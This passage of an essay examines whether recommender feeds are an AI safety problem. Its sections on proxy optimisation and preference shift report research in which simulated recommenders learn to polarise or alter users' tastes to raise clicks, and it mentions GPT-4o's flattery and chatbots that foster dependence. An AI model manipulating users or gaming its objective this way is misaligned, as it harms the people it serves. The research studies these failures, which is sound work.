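Most compulsive use falls inside the York boundary, because a person who wants to cut down and keeps failing will usually feel at least frustrated, and frustration is on the York list. Whether the feed is unsafe then depends on how many users it harms and how badly. Lost sleep can also count as physical harm, even for someone who enjoyed staying up.

The definition seems to exclude a student whose concentration has slowly got worse but who has not noticed or does not mind, because she feels no distress. Yet Fearnley and colleagues name "cognitive atrophy" among the harms that safety assessors should look for. To cover her case consistently, they would have to define psychological harm to include impairment as well as suffering.

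This view excludes polarisation as a harm to society, but its low threshold for harm means that some of the effects on individuals still count. Affective polarisation is largely hostile feeling, and anger is also on the York list. If a feed makes a million partisans furious with one another, it has harmed each of them a little, and an assessor could in principle survey them and rate the harm. The effects on the country still do not count, such as a parliament that can no longer pass a budget or a losing party that rejects an election result. This ranks harms oddly, since a user's irritation at a political post counts but the breakdown of an election does not unless it frightens or injures someone.

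Radicalisation is the hardest of the three. A lonely man's feed might lead him to a violent movement, where he finds friends and a purpose. An assessor who looked only for distress in users would find nothing wrong, but if the man then attacks strangers, they suffer physical harm. Fearnley and colleagues write mostly about protecting users, but their boundary doesn't require the victim to be a user. Engineers at a nuclear plant similarly count harm to people who live downwind. The *Online Safety Act 2023* explicitly includes harm that occurs when content leads one person to do something that harms another.

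The attack therefore falls inside the boundary, but the York group's practical argument gives a reason to exclude it. Whether the man turns violent may depend on his friends, the police, the political climate and how easily he can get a weapon, and it may take years. Fearnley and colleagues argue that these same features make systemic harms too hard to assess. If that difficulty justifies excluding polarisation, it also justifies excluding much radicalisation. Otherwise, they need another reason to exclude polarisation. An engineer could avoid estimating the chance of an attack by treating the recommendation of violent propaganda as a hazard and forbidding it. That would still miss a convert who never hurts anyone but campaigns to abolish elections.

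### Pollution and other replies

Defenders of the Safety Conception, who count work against any harm from AI as safety work, can point out that system safety already includes environmental damage. Like political harm, pollution can be slow and indirect, and its effects depend on political decisions. Engineers learned to assess it by working with outside specialists, which Fearnley and colleagues offer as a model for working with psychologists. They can argue that engineers could work with political scientists in the same way. The York group could answer that nobody has a test for a feed's effect on a democracy comparable to a chemist's test for mercury in a river. That is a fair description of measurement today, but measurement may improve, and a definition that depends on it would then have to change.

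Engineers have also had some success applying their methods to harms other than injury. Rismani and colleagues used STPA on a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin pump and an image generator. Their lists of losses included patients' privacy, the comfort and autonomy of people with diabetes, and creativity and diversity in art. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon had already used STPA and an older method to find social and ethical hazards in image generators. Interviews with 30 practitioners, reported in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, suggest that such methods can structure this work but are hard to fit into a fast-moving industry.

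These studies answer only part of the York objection. They show that engineers can identify harms of this sort, but not that they can estimate how likely the harms are or say how much harm is tolerable. Leveson offers a way to avoid estimating likelihood. She judges risk by how well a system's controls enforce its safety constraints, instead of multiplying probability by severity. Her approach would let a company check its feed without forecasting the chance of a divided society, provided it had good grounds for choosing the constraints.

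As for overload, a broad concept of safety does not require one agency or team to handle everything. Medicine includes both dermatology and heart surgery, and nobody expects one doctor to practise both. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to record any losses they deliberately exclude. A team could therefore study self-harm and set polarisation aside without claiming that polarisation is unrelated to safety.

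The label matters because it can determine who acts. Axios (2025), in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, reported experts' concern that American and British moves to treat AI safety mainly as security could leave out ethical problems such as bias. Calling polarisation an ethical matter could similarly leave it to people who cannot change a feed. However, the York group reasonably worries that a company might advertise a feed as safe for democracy when no one could test the claim.

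Fearnley and Habli suggest a practice that would help with both concerns. In industries such as rail and nuclear power, companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. As the meaning of safety widens, Fearnley and Habli want developers to say which harms a safety case covers and for whom they have made the risk acceptable. A platform could then present its evidence on self-harm among teenagers and state that it had not assessed the feed's effect on politics.

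## The view that the system is pursuing the wrong goal

Researchers in AI alignment study how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They begin with what the system optimises, rather than with a list of harms as a safety case does. They call a feed misaligned if it optimises something other than what people want or value, and many suspect that this mismatch is an underlying cause of compulsive use, radicalisation and polarisation.

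Proponents of this view argue that a feed optimises a proxy, usually engagement, that differs from what people value, and that the gap widens as the feed optimises the proxy more powerfully. Few people dispute that engagement is an imperfect proxy. The claim that the gap widens is less obvious, and an invented example helps to show when it matters.

Suppose a system scores videos on their power to attract clicks, which is the sum of their value to the viewer and their bait, such as a misleading title. Value and bait are independent and vary in the same way from video to video, so on average value makes up half of any score. A weak system finds a video that scores 4 and delivers 2 points of value. A stronger system searches more widely and finds one that scores 10 and delivers 5. The gap between score and value has grown from 2 to 5, yet the viewer is better off. Stronger optimisation hurts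 the viewer only if something else is also true, for example that bait itself does damage, or that creators switch to bait because it is cheaper to make than anything valuable.

### From Russell to "functional misalignment"

The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the argument to a wide audience in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his view that nobody can list every goal, exception and caveat and weight them all correctly, so a machine that optimises a fixed description of our goals will inevitably be misaligned. In the book, Russell gave social media as an existing example. He wrote that an algorithm that maximises clicks does so by changing users to make them more predictable, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. He counted a resurgence of fascism among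 the consequences.

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a post on a forum about how to do the most good, Vendrov and Nixon proposed fixing feeds as a cause for donors and researchers. They wrote that companies use enormous computing power and thousands of engineers to raise metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about". They argued that a better feed would serve what they called the user's extrapolated volition, which is what the user would want with more information and time to think. They also blamed existing feeds for addiction, damaged relationships and radicalisation.

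Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was unconvinced by the list of harms. He thought many of the supposed problems predated recommender systems. He considered armchair theory about a technology that billions of people use "only slightly better than a monkey throwing darts", and said that even data of middling quality should outweigh it. He concluded that he could not tell whether feeds were harmful. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", but maintained that their main argument did not depend on it. A proxy can be wrong before anyone has shown that it hurts people, but without evidence of harm it is hard to say how much the error matters.

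The companies' own repairs are better evidence of the mismatch itself. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes clickbait as one of the earliest recognised cases of misalignment in recommender systems. YouTube switched from clicks to watch time, and Yahoo, Facebook and others similarly began measuring how long people stayed on a page. Facebook and the news app Flipboard later trained software on examples that people had labelled as clickbait, which worked better than the hand-made measures.

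In most such repairs, according to Stray and colleagues, designers notice a problem, find a way to detect it automatically, and adjust the ranking. They criticise this routine because it often starts after a problem is widespread and favours problems that designers and their friends happen to notice. A repair can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. Ranking by time spent in the app instead of clicks, for example, may reduce clickbait but could increase addiction.

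Lerman has since proposed a reason to expect the gap to persist, called functional misalignment. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and more alike from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. A system trained to predict behaviour therefore becomes best at provoking such reactions. For example, a girl may linger over pictures of idealised bodies out of envy, and the feed then shows her more. More data would not help, because it would record more of the same reactions, and a more accurate model might widen the gap. Lerman's paper is a conceptual argument that draws on other people's experiments. It makes it plausible that mental illness and polarisation share a cause, but does not establish how large the effect on either is.

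### Changing the user

A system can also raise its score by changing what the user wants, which is called preference shift. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can get better at predicting, or it can make its audience easier to predict by driving away users who are hard to predict or altering the tastes of those who stay. In news recommendation, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike regard changing the audience as a form of cheating, because the designers wanted the system to predict the interests that users already had.

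A two-day example with invented numbers shows where the incentive comes from. A feed recommends one video today and one tomorrow. A user currently has a 0.5 chance of clicking on a video of type X and a 0.3 chance of clicking on one of type Y. If she sees a Y video today, she starts to like them, and her chance of clicking on one tomorrow rises to 0.8.

| Plan | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Total |
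|---|---|---|---|
| Show X twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Show Y twice | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A short-sighted system, which optimises only for the next click, shows her X today because 0.5 is more than 0.3, and does the same tomorrow. A long-horizon system maximises the total, so it shows her Y and changes her tastes. It only has to find that this plan scores higher, which requires no concept of taste and no wish to manipulate anyone.

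Showing Y is the better choice for the system only if it raises tomorrow's chance of a click above 0.7 and the system counts a click tomorrow as worth at least two-thirds of a click today. The calculation is the same whether Y stands for chess lessons or conspiracy theories, so it cannot show whether the change is bad for her.

### Experiments on simulated users

Long-horizon recommenders usually rely on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of actions. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested such a system on simulated users with political preferences. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 0.1 chance of clicking on each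 of the other two kinds. Drawing on research on polarisation, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that posts from the opposing side strengthen partisans' preference for their own.

The system learned to exploit this. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. It then showed a left-wing user mostly right-wing posts, which she rarely clicked on but which strengthened her leaning, and in the second half showed her the left-wing posts she now liked more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It left centrists alone because it had no way to shift their views in this simulation. A cruder strategy, which picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. Yet the system learned the polarising strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

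They call this user tampering and define it without reference to intent. A system exploits tampering if it would have learned to recommend something different had recommendations not affected users' tastes. In the two-day example, Y would then stay at 0.3 and the system would show X, so its choice of Y counts as tampering.

Krueger and colleagues found that a system can pick up this incentive even when its designers have tried to make it short-sighted. Their toy news feed made users more interested in whatever subject it put at the top, and users who liked the top article came back more often. They trained 20 short-sighted recommenders side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This improved accuracy, but users' interests also drifted faster and further than without it. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate,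 which fits the worry that stronger optimisers cause more trouble. A company does something somewhat similar when it tests several versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one with the most returning users, although the experiment does not show that this would have the same result.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to detect changes in users' tastes before a company releases the recommender that would cause them. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, and used it to forecast how tastes would change under a different recommender. They then scored the recommended items against three sets of tastes: those the user had at the time, those the user started with, and those the user would have developed through "natural" shifts, meaning the shifts that occur under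 a random feed.

| Items judged by | Short-sighted system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system scored best on the usual measure, engagement under the user's current tastes, and worst on the other two. The short-sighted system also shifted users' tastes, though less. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-horizon system to do well on all three measures at once, it shifted tastes less than before, but its engagement fell by about 30%.

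The researchers built all three simulations on the assumption that recommendations change tastes, and Carroll and colleagues also chose conditions in which a long-horizon system would benefit from changing them. The experiments are therefore good evidence of what an optimiser does when it can change people, but they don't show how easily real feeds can do so. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their simulation highly abstracted, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable shift occurs in practice.

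The simulations weaken one of Shah's other points. He argued that alignment is about systems that act deliberately and make plans in new situations, which he thought recommender systems don't do. The simulated systems shifted users' preferences without planning. But they needed some way to benefit from later clicks, which many real rankers largely lack. X's, for instance, scores posts by the user's likely reactions to each one. YouTube and Meta have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendation, so the concern extends beyond simulations. Even so, the clear evidence from deployed systems is mostly about problems caused by poor proxies, such as clickbait or the flattery for which OpenAI's GPT-4o became notorious. It is much harder to get evidence that a deployed feed learned to change its users because doing so increased later clicks. Field experiments on ranking can show whether a feed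 alters people's attitudes, but the change could be accidental.

### Should earlier or later preferences decide?

In the two-day example, the feed changes the user's tastes, and her click rates can serve as a rough measure of how much she likes each type of video. By her tastes today, two Y videos are worth 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and two X videos are worth 1.0, so the feed has served her badly. By her tastes tomorrow, two Y videos are worth 1.6 and two X videos are still worth 1.0, so it has served her well.

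Judging a system by users' later preferences gives it credit for any lasting change it makes to them. Carroll and colleagues note that a feed could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still appear to perform well, as long as the user stayed engaged. According to the forum essay *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, Russell asks whether it would ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to prefer B instead.

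People sometimes want their preferences to change. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, and people take courses in classical music in the hope of coming to like it. Judging a system by users' earlier preferences would count such changes as losses, and a feed that tried to satisfy only those preferences would keep everyone's tastes fixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics on her own, but whose feed keeps hiding it because it relies on an outdated picture of her. Comparing the system with a random feed allows for some change, but a random feed also influences people, and there is no particular reason to trust its influence.

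The philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, offers a test that favours neither the earlier nor the later self. He borrows Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which people have spontaneously, and second-order desires, which they endorse on reflection. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, and wishes she had the courage to paint, acts every day on a desire she does not endorse. Brown argues that people live authentically when they act on desires they endorse and know themselves well enough to tell which those are.

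Clicks show which wants people act on, but they are weak evidence of which wants people endorse. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos, find them eye-catching but a waste of time, or hate them and be unable to look away. He may also have watched nothing because his spouse started talking to him. The log is the same in each case. Brown cites an experiment in which 78% of participants set limits on their own screen time that they could not easily override, and kept them for weeks. This suggests that many people do not endorse all of their use.

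Brown's test also allows for feeds that change people for the better. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. Her earlier tastes would be a poor standard for judging those recommendations. But Brown also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who is shown a lot of conservative religious content because of where she lives. She concludes instead that she must be behaving like a conservative, and distances herself from her family. Brown therefore wants feeds to explain their recommendations as well as ask users what they want.

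The test applies clearly to compulsive use, since Frankfurt's own example of a person at odds with himself is an addict who wishes to stop. It works less well for radicalisation, because a convert may wholeheartedly endorse his new beliefs. An assessor could also ask whether he endorses how he came to hold them, once he knows that the feed showed him the movement's videos because they kept him watching. He might say yes, and a test of the user's own desires would still not account for harm to anyone he went on to attack.

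Finding out what users endorse is also difficult in practice. Stray and colleagues suggest showing people a summary of their past month's use and asking how well it matches their goals. Such surveys reach only those who answer, and people may disown harmless fun when asked to reflect on it. Brown acknowledges that many users ignore the controls they already have.

Users could instead try to train the feed by refusing what they don't endorse. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a person who decides rationally whether to start watching or listening but stops on impulse. Suppose she wants calm music while she works, but listens to it for only 5 minutes at a time and to a favourite singer for 20. A system that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer unless she accepts the singer less than a quarter of the time (5 ÷ 20). With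 each refusal, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. In the model, only people who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, and the algorithm in effect trains the others to suit its objective. Adding a button for signalling disapproval, even one that takes some effort to press, greatly reduces how far ahead users must look. The result is purely theoretical, but it counts against the idea that people who dislike their feeds could easily have corrected them.

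### "It does what its owner wants"

Critics of the alignment view can reply that the software is working as intended. In slides for a workshop, Matija Franklin (2022) wrote that recommendation algorithms "are doing what they were designed to do", which is to make money for their owners by increasing the time people spend online. If so, calling the problem "misalignment" makes a conflict of interest sound like an engineering mistake, when the fault lies in a business model that sells users' attention to advertisers.

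The objection is right that a system can only be misaligned with somebody's goals. Stray and colleagues want recommendations to match the goals of users, designers and society as a whole, and these goals differ. Sometimes a bad proxy also hurts the company, as Facebook's extra notifications eventually did. In those cases, a better measure of long-term use would help the company and perhaps its users. But when a habit that users regret is profitable for years, a better measure of the company's goals will only make the feed better at sustaining the habit.

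Vendrov and Nixon are more hopeful about companies' incentives. They argue that even if users would value aligned feeds, no single company invests enough in them because the research is difficult and its benefits would spread to competitors. They expect the industry to adopt aligned feeds once somebody shows that they are practical and profitable. That depends on users rewarding the change. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the system with a penalty had less engagement than even the short-sighted one, which would matter to a company that depends on advertising. A subscription service has less reason to maximise viewing time, but it still needs a proxy for deciding what to show next. Lerman expects little from better objectives alone and argues for limits on what platforms may optimise.

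A harm that stems from the business model can still be a safety failure. A car with weak brakes is unsafe even if the carmaker chose them to save money. But the business model does affect the remedy, because researchers who give a company a better measure of users' interests achieve little if the company earns more by ignoring it.

### When the mismatch is trivial

The other difficulty is that no proxy is perfect, so every recommender system fails by this standard, even when hardly anyone would call the result a safety failure. A music service that plays a few too many familiar songs is misaligned, and one that nudges a listener towards jazz because jazz fans listen for longer meets the definition of user tampering.

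Defenders of this view can point to how much time people spend on these systems. Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human life every year. If better-aligned feeds would improve that time by 1%, people lose the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually with the current ones. But the 1% is a guess, and Vendrov and Nixon say the true figure could be a hundred times larger or smaller. Even if the figure were exact, many people would hesitate to treat a billion slightly duller evenings as equivalent to a smaller number of deaths.

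A more promising reply is that the wrong goal is a hazard that becomes more dangerous as the system gets better at pursuing it. An analyst can trace a path from the proxy to an injury in the earlier example of a video feed that serves self-harm videos, but not in the case of a music recommender that plays too many familiar songs. The mismatch between proxy and value is the same kind of error in both systems, so anyone who calls only the video feed unsafe must also say which harms count and how likely they have to be.

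## The view that safety is the wrong label

Some critics doubt that feeds belong under the heading of safety at all, so they would not try to settle which harms count. Many of them accept that a feed can do damage but object to the label. Some argue that ranking is a form of speech, or that adults may watch what they like. Others argue that the word disguises political choices as technical ones, or that safety should mean preventing catastrophe. People with opposing political aims can share this objection, such as a lawyer who wants governments to leave feeds alone and a campaigner who wants voters to control them.

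### Publication or product?

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube. According to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, the underlying question is whether the law should treat a feed as protected publishing or as a product whose design courts can judge for safety.

Publishing has two main protections in the United States. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and the courts have long applied it to editors' choices about what to print. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents most lawsuits against a website over what its users post. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote the post but not Meta. The same rule protects a small forum, or a person who forwards an email.

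Plaintiffs' lawyers have found a way around Section 230 by suing over a platform's design instead of its content. Mike Masnick attacks this approach in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta…* (2026). He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same endless scrolling, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but where every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would be addicted to it or sue. He concludes that the harm comes from the posts, so a claim about how the app delivers them is really a claim about what users said. Every search engine and forum also has to order its content somehow, even if only by newest first, so the same kind of claim could reach them all. Goldman (2026), in *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction Bellwether Trial*, likewise calls the line between design and publication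 "illusory".

The worry is that companies would hide helpful posts to avoid being sued. Posts in a support group for people recovering from eating disorders use many of the same words as posts that encourage the illness, so a cautious company might hide both.

The Supreme Court gave this view of ranking some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited large platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform creates an expressive product when it selects and arranges other people's posts, much as a newspaper editor or parade organiser does (FindLaw, 2024). A state may not rearrange that product because it dislikes the mix of opinions. The Court did not decide whether the laws were valid. It sent the cases back because the lower courts had considered the laws' effect only on the main feeds,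 and not on services such as Gmail or Etsy.

Under Section 230 the posts are the users' speech, and under *Moody* the feed can be the platform's. These ideas are compatible because a platform can express itself by choosing which posts to show, even though users wrote them. The digital rights group EFF reads *Moody* broadly and compares platforms to bookstores, newsstands and art galleries. The privacy group EPIC reads it more narrowly in *In NetChoice Cases Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class…*, arguing that a majority agreed only that platforms express themselves when they remove or demote posts under their own content rules.

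In a footnote that supports the narrower reading, Kagan wrote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to what users do online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, suggested that the law might be different for an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the outcome, noted that Facebook and YouTube each produce more than four petabytes of data a day, which no human editor could review. He asked whether algorithmic decisions that even programmers cannot explain are as expressive as an editor's.

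A typical platform removes posts that break its rules and ranks the rest largely by predicted engagement. *Moody* protects the removal, but its footnote leaves open whether the ranking is protected. A company may therefore have a stronger claim to protection when it ranks posts according to its opinions than when it ranks them by predicted engagement.

Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* answers the paint-drying argument by reversing it. It describes a hypothetical Instagram that keeps its posts about self-harm and eating disorders but makes users tap a button to see each new post, does not autoplay videos, and sends no notifications. According to Platformer, fewer people would obviously come to harm. Neither thought experiment is evidence, but together they make it plausible that content and delivery both contribute to harm. A delivery feature can be a defect even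 if it causes harm only in combination with certain content.

Platformer adds that some features can be judged without judging any message. The videos on YouTube are the same whether or not the next one starts by itself. But it concedes that design and content lie on a spectrum, because an algorithm that promoted only educational material would change both. Four possible rules show the range:

| Rule | What the rule-maker has to judge |
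|---|---|
| Videos do not start by themselves unless the user asks | How the app behaves |
| The app sends teenagers no notifications after midnight | The time and the user's age |
| The feed does not rank videos by expected viewing time | Which behaviour should count, although this changes what people see |
| The feed does not rank a post higher for expressing contempt | What the post says |

The reply works well for the first two rules and badly for the last. However, autoplay and notifications are not recommender systems. They deliver what the recommender system chose, so someone could win the argument about them without settling the dispute about ranking.

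The rule about viewing time is the hard case because it mentions no opinion and a government could defend it as a way to protect sleep. Kagan explained that even under the more lenient test for laws affecting speech, the government needs a substantial interest that is unrelated to suppressing expression. A rule against contempt would probably fail that test, because its purpose is to change the mix of opinions. American law therefore seems to leave more room for action against compulsive use than against polarisation.

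This limits what governments may do about a feed, but it does not show that the feed is safe. A diet can make a magazine's readers ill even if the magazine had the right to print it. If a platform decided for itself that rewarding contempt was unsafe and stopped doing it, *Moody* would protect that choice.

### Adults who like their feeds

Plenty of entertainment is meant to be hard to put down. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers, and people have long bought newspapers that flatter their politics. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. By that standard, a man who watches videos for three hours every night, or follows only commentators from his own party, has made a choice that a safety team should not correct.

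The objection to paternalism is stronger because a change to a feed affects so many people at once. Goldman points out that a redesign meant to help users who suffer will also change the service for communities that benefit from it, and that these communities had no voice in the Los Angeles trial. He notes some evidence that social media helped the plaintiff cope with trauma elsewhere in her life, so she may have belonged to both groups. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* quotes a critic who thinks heavy social media use is bad for people but that the solution could be worse than the harm. It also reports the concern that publishers of bad news could be liable on the same theory, because reading bad news is also linked to poor mental health.

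Mill exempted children from his harm principle, and much of the public argument about feeds concerns children. The exemption also burdens adults, because a platform that treats children differently has to find out which users are children, and may have to ask adults to prove their age.

For adults, the argument depends on their use of a feed reflecting what they want. Compulsive users' behaviour doesn't, and respecting their choices may mean making it easier for them to stop. Scientists dispute how common compulsive use is, but the participants in Brown's example who locked themselves into screen-time limits were adults who wanted their use restricted.

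Some protections also leave the choice with the user. Platformer's button lets anyone keep watching. If a contented viewer watches 200 short videos a day and each tap takes a second, the button adds a little over three minutes to his day, and he could avoid even that if the app let him turn autoplay back on. Someone who watches as many videos but is trying to stop gets 200 chances to do so. Hiding partisan videos from an adult who has asked for them is much harder to defend, because it takes away something he wants and would still want on reflection.

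Mill's principle does not protect radicalisation that ends in violence, since the victims are other people. Polarisation is less clear, because one person's taste for partisan commentary does no measurable harm to anyone else, but millions of people with the same taste may together harm a country.

Consent affects how much risk is acceptable more than it affects whether a hazard exists. Motorcycles are dangerous even to people who choose to ride them, and most countries let adults ride them but require working brakes. Similarly, an adult's right to an absorbing feed is compatible with safety standards for how the feed works.

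### Who decides what is divisive?

Imagine that a platform's safety team trains software to detect "divisive" posts and show them to fewer people. During a transport strike, the union's posts attract furious replies, so the software demotes them. The team reports that divisiveness has fallen by 8%, and the company records this as an improvement in safety. Nobody at the company meant to take the employers' side, but the union has lost much of its audience when it most needed one.

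Critics of the label object to depoliticisation, which means treating a dispute over power and values as a technical problem for specialists. The word "safety" makes this easier because hardly anyone opposes safety and a safety problem seems to call for an expert rather than a vote. Setting a target for divisiveness requires deciding how much conflict a democracy should have, and neither a company's engineers nor a regulator's staff have special knowledge of that.

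People who would agree on little else support parts of this argument. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that harm reduction leaves out questions of power and legitimacy, and they point to Lazar's work on those questions. In *Moody*, Alito and Justice Clarence Thomas wanted courts to take seriously the idea that platforms are common carriers, businesses that must serve every customer. Alito called Facebook and YouTube the modern equivalent of the public square and wrote of their "enormous power". Kagan rejected Texas's attempt to rebalance the feeds, but she named competition law as a proper way for government to protect access to varied sources. Platformer warns that a law against recommending posts about drugs or eating disorders to children could later expand to cover posts about dissidents or LGBT people.

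Critics of the safety label agree that control over a feed is an issue even if the feed harms no one. A soothing feed would still be a problem if one person could adjust it before an election. None of these critics accuses safety engineers of hiding politics behind technical language.

Avoiding the word "safety" would still leave the decision with companies rather than voters, however. Companies already decide how much weight to give a reply or a like, and they can change it without asking anyone outside. A platform with no safety team still favours some posts over others. A safety framework could require the company to publish its choices, name the losses it is trying to prevent and answer objections, which would make the politics of those choices easier to see. Lazar and Nelson's broad definition of safety already treats the pursuit of power as part of the danger.

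Some decisions about feeds involve very little politics. Almost nobody defends showing a distressed teenager a long run of self-harm videos. The charge that the safety label depoliticises decisions is most convincing where people disagree about whether the outcome is bad, as they do with polarisation. In those cases a safety team can supply evidence about what a ranking rule does, but it has no authority to choose the goal.

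### Keeping the word for catastrophe

Some researchers use "AI safety" mainly for threats to humanity's future. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), who describe the AI safety problem as the possibility that sufficiently advanced systems will threaten human survival or permanently disempower people. Those who want to keep this usage fear that if one word covers both an engineered pandemic and a teenager's lost sleep, money and attention may go to whichever harm is easier to see.

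A person can make this argument without thinking that lost sleep is trivial. Societies can usually learn from a bad feed, because users complain, researchers study it and the company can change the ranking. They cannot learn this way from a disaster that permits no recovery, so people who work on such disasters have to act on weaker evidence, before there are victims to count. If one field covers both kinds of harm, the standards for one may spread to the other. Governments might wait for proof of a catastrophe, or rush to restrict speech because somebody called an ordinary harm an emergency.

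Institutions do limit what they cover, but not always by severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. Over 100 experts provided guidance, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report concentrates on risks at the frontier of these systems' abilities, whereas the 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It groups risks into misuse, malfunctions, and the effects of widespread use on jobs and human autonomy, with no separate heading for recommender systems.

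Bengio and colleagues do mention social media platforms when they discuss manipulation, which they define as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. They list the role of AI systems that distribute content, "such as social media platforms", among the gaps in the evidence. In experiments, AI-generated content changes people's beliefs at least as effectively as non-experts do, but there is little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or effective outside the laboratory. Products optimised for engagement, including some companion chatbots, can foster psychological dependence and reinforce harmful beliefs.

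The report returns to companion chatbots, which are designed to engage users emotionally, under the heading of autonomy. Some of these products have tens of millions of users. Several studies associate heavy use with loneliness and less contact with other people, while others find that chatbots relieve loneliness or have no measurable effect. The report also cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT, a more general product, in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, highlights another example from the same part of the report, in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumours was 6% lower after several months of performing colonoscopies with AI assistance.

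Loneliness and fading skills are not catastrophes, so the scope that Bengio and colleagues chose depends on the kind of technology rather than the severity of the harm. It includes a companion chatbot that makes its user dependent but largely excludes a video feed that does the same, although the feed's user may be no better off. They present this narrower scope as a division of labour with other bodies, including a scientific panel at the United Nations, so it is weak support for the claim that harm from feeds is not a safety matter.

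Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that under a broader definition of safety, work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. They argue that a definition limited to future disasters would let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They also think that researchers with wider social expertise may have new ideas about catastrophic risks.

A more direct reply is that ordinary harms can themselves lead to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but their combined effect may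 be irreversible. In her main scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, economic instability and the loss of rights make one another worse. AI assistants embedded in recommender systems contribute by steadily pressuring people and adapting to their reactions.

Small harms do not always accumulate, though. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and can regain up to 3 points a year. If new disruptions remove 2 points a year, it recovers fully each time. If they remove 4, it loses a point a year and is down to 60 after 40 years, when a shock it would once have survived might break it. The argument depends on damage outpacing recovery, and nobody has a unit for either, whereas scientists can measure greenhouse gases.

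Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the critical thresholds, and she accepts that not every social risk could threaten civilisation. Bengio and colleagues, whose writing group included her, say that losses of individual autonomy could add up to wider damage to society, but call the possibility "highly speculative". Her argument is a good reason not to dismiss a harm merely because each instance is small, but it does not show that feeds are bringing a collapse closer.

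The three harms also rank differently if the concern is harm that accumulates. The York group would assess compulsive use and leave polarisation to politics. A researcher worried about gradual collapse would have more reason to study polarisation, because people who despise one another may fail to cooperate in the next crisis, whereas the sleep lost to compulsive use mostly harms the user.

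## Do feeds cause compulsive use and mental harm?

Critics of feeds often combine three claims: that people use feeds more than they want to, that this use harms their mental health, and that the ranking or another part of the design is responsible, rather than the posts themselves or the pull of friends who are online. Any of these could be true without the others. Someone can waste an hour every night on videos without becoming more depressed. A teenager can be miserable on a social network because of how her classmates treat her there, regardless of how the posts are ordered. The evidence is strongest for overuse and weakest for the role of ranking.

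### Paying to be stopped

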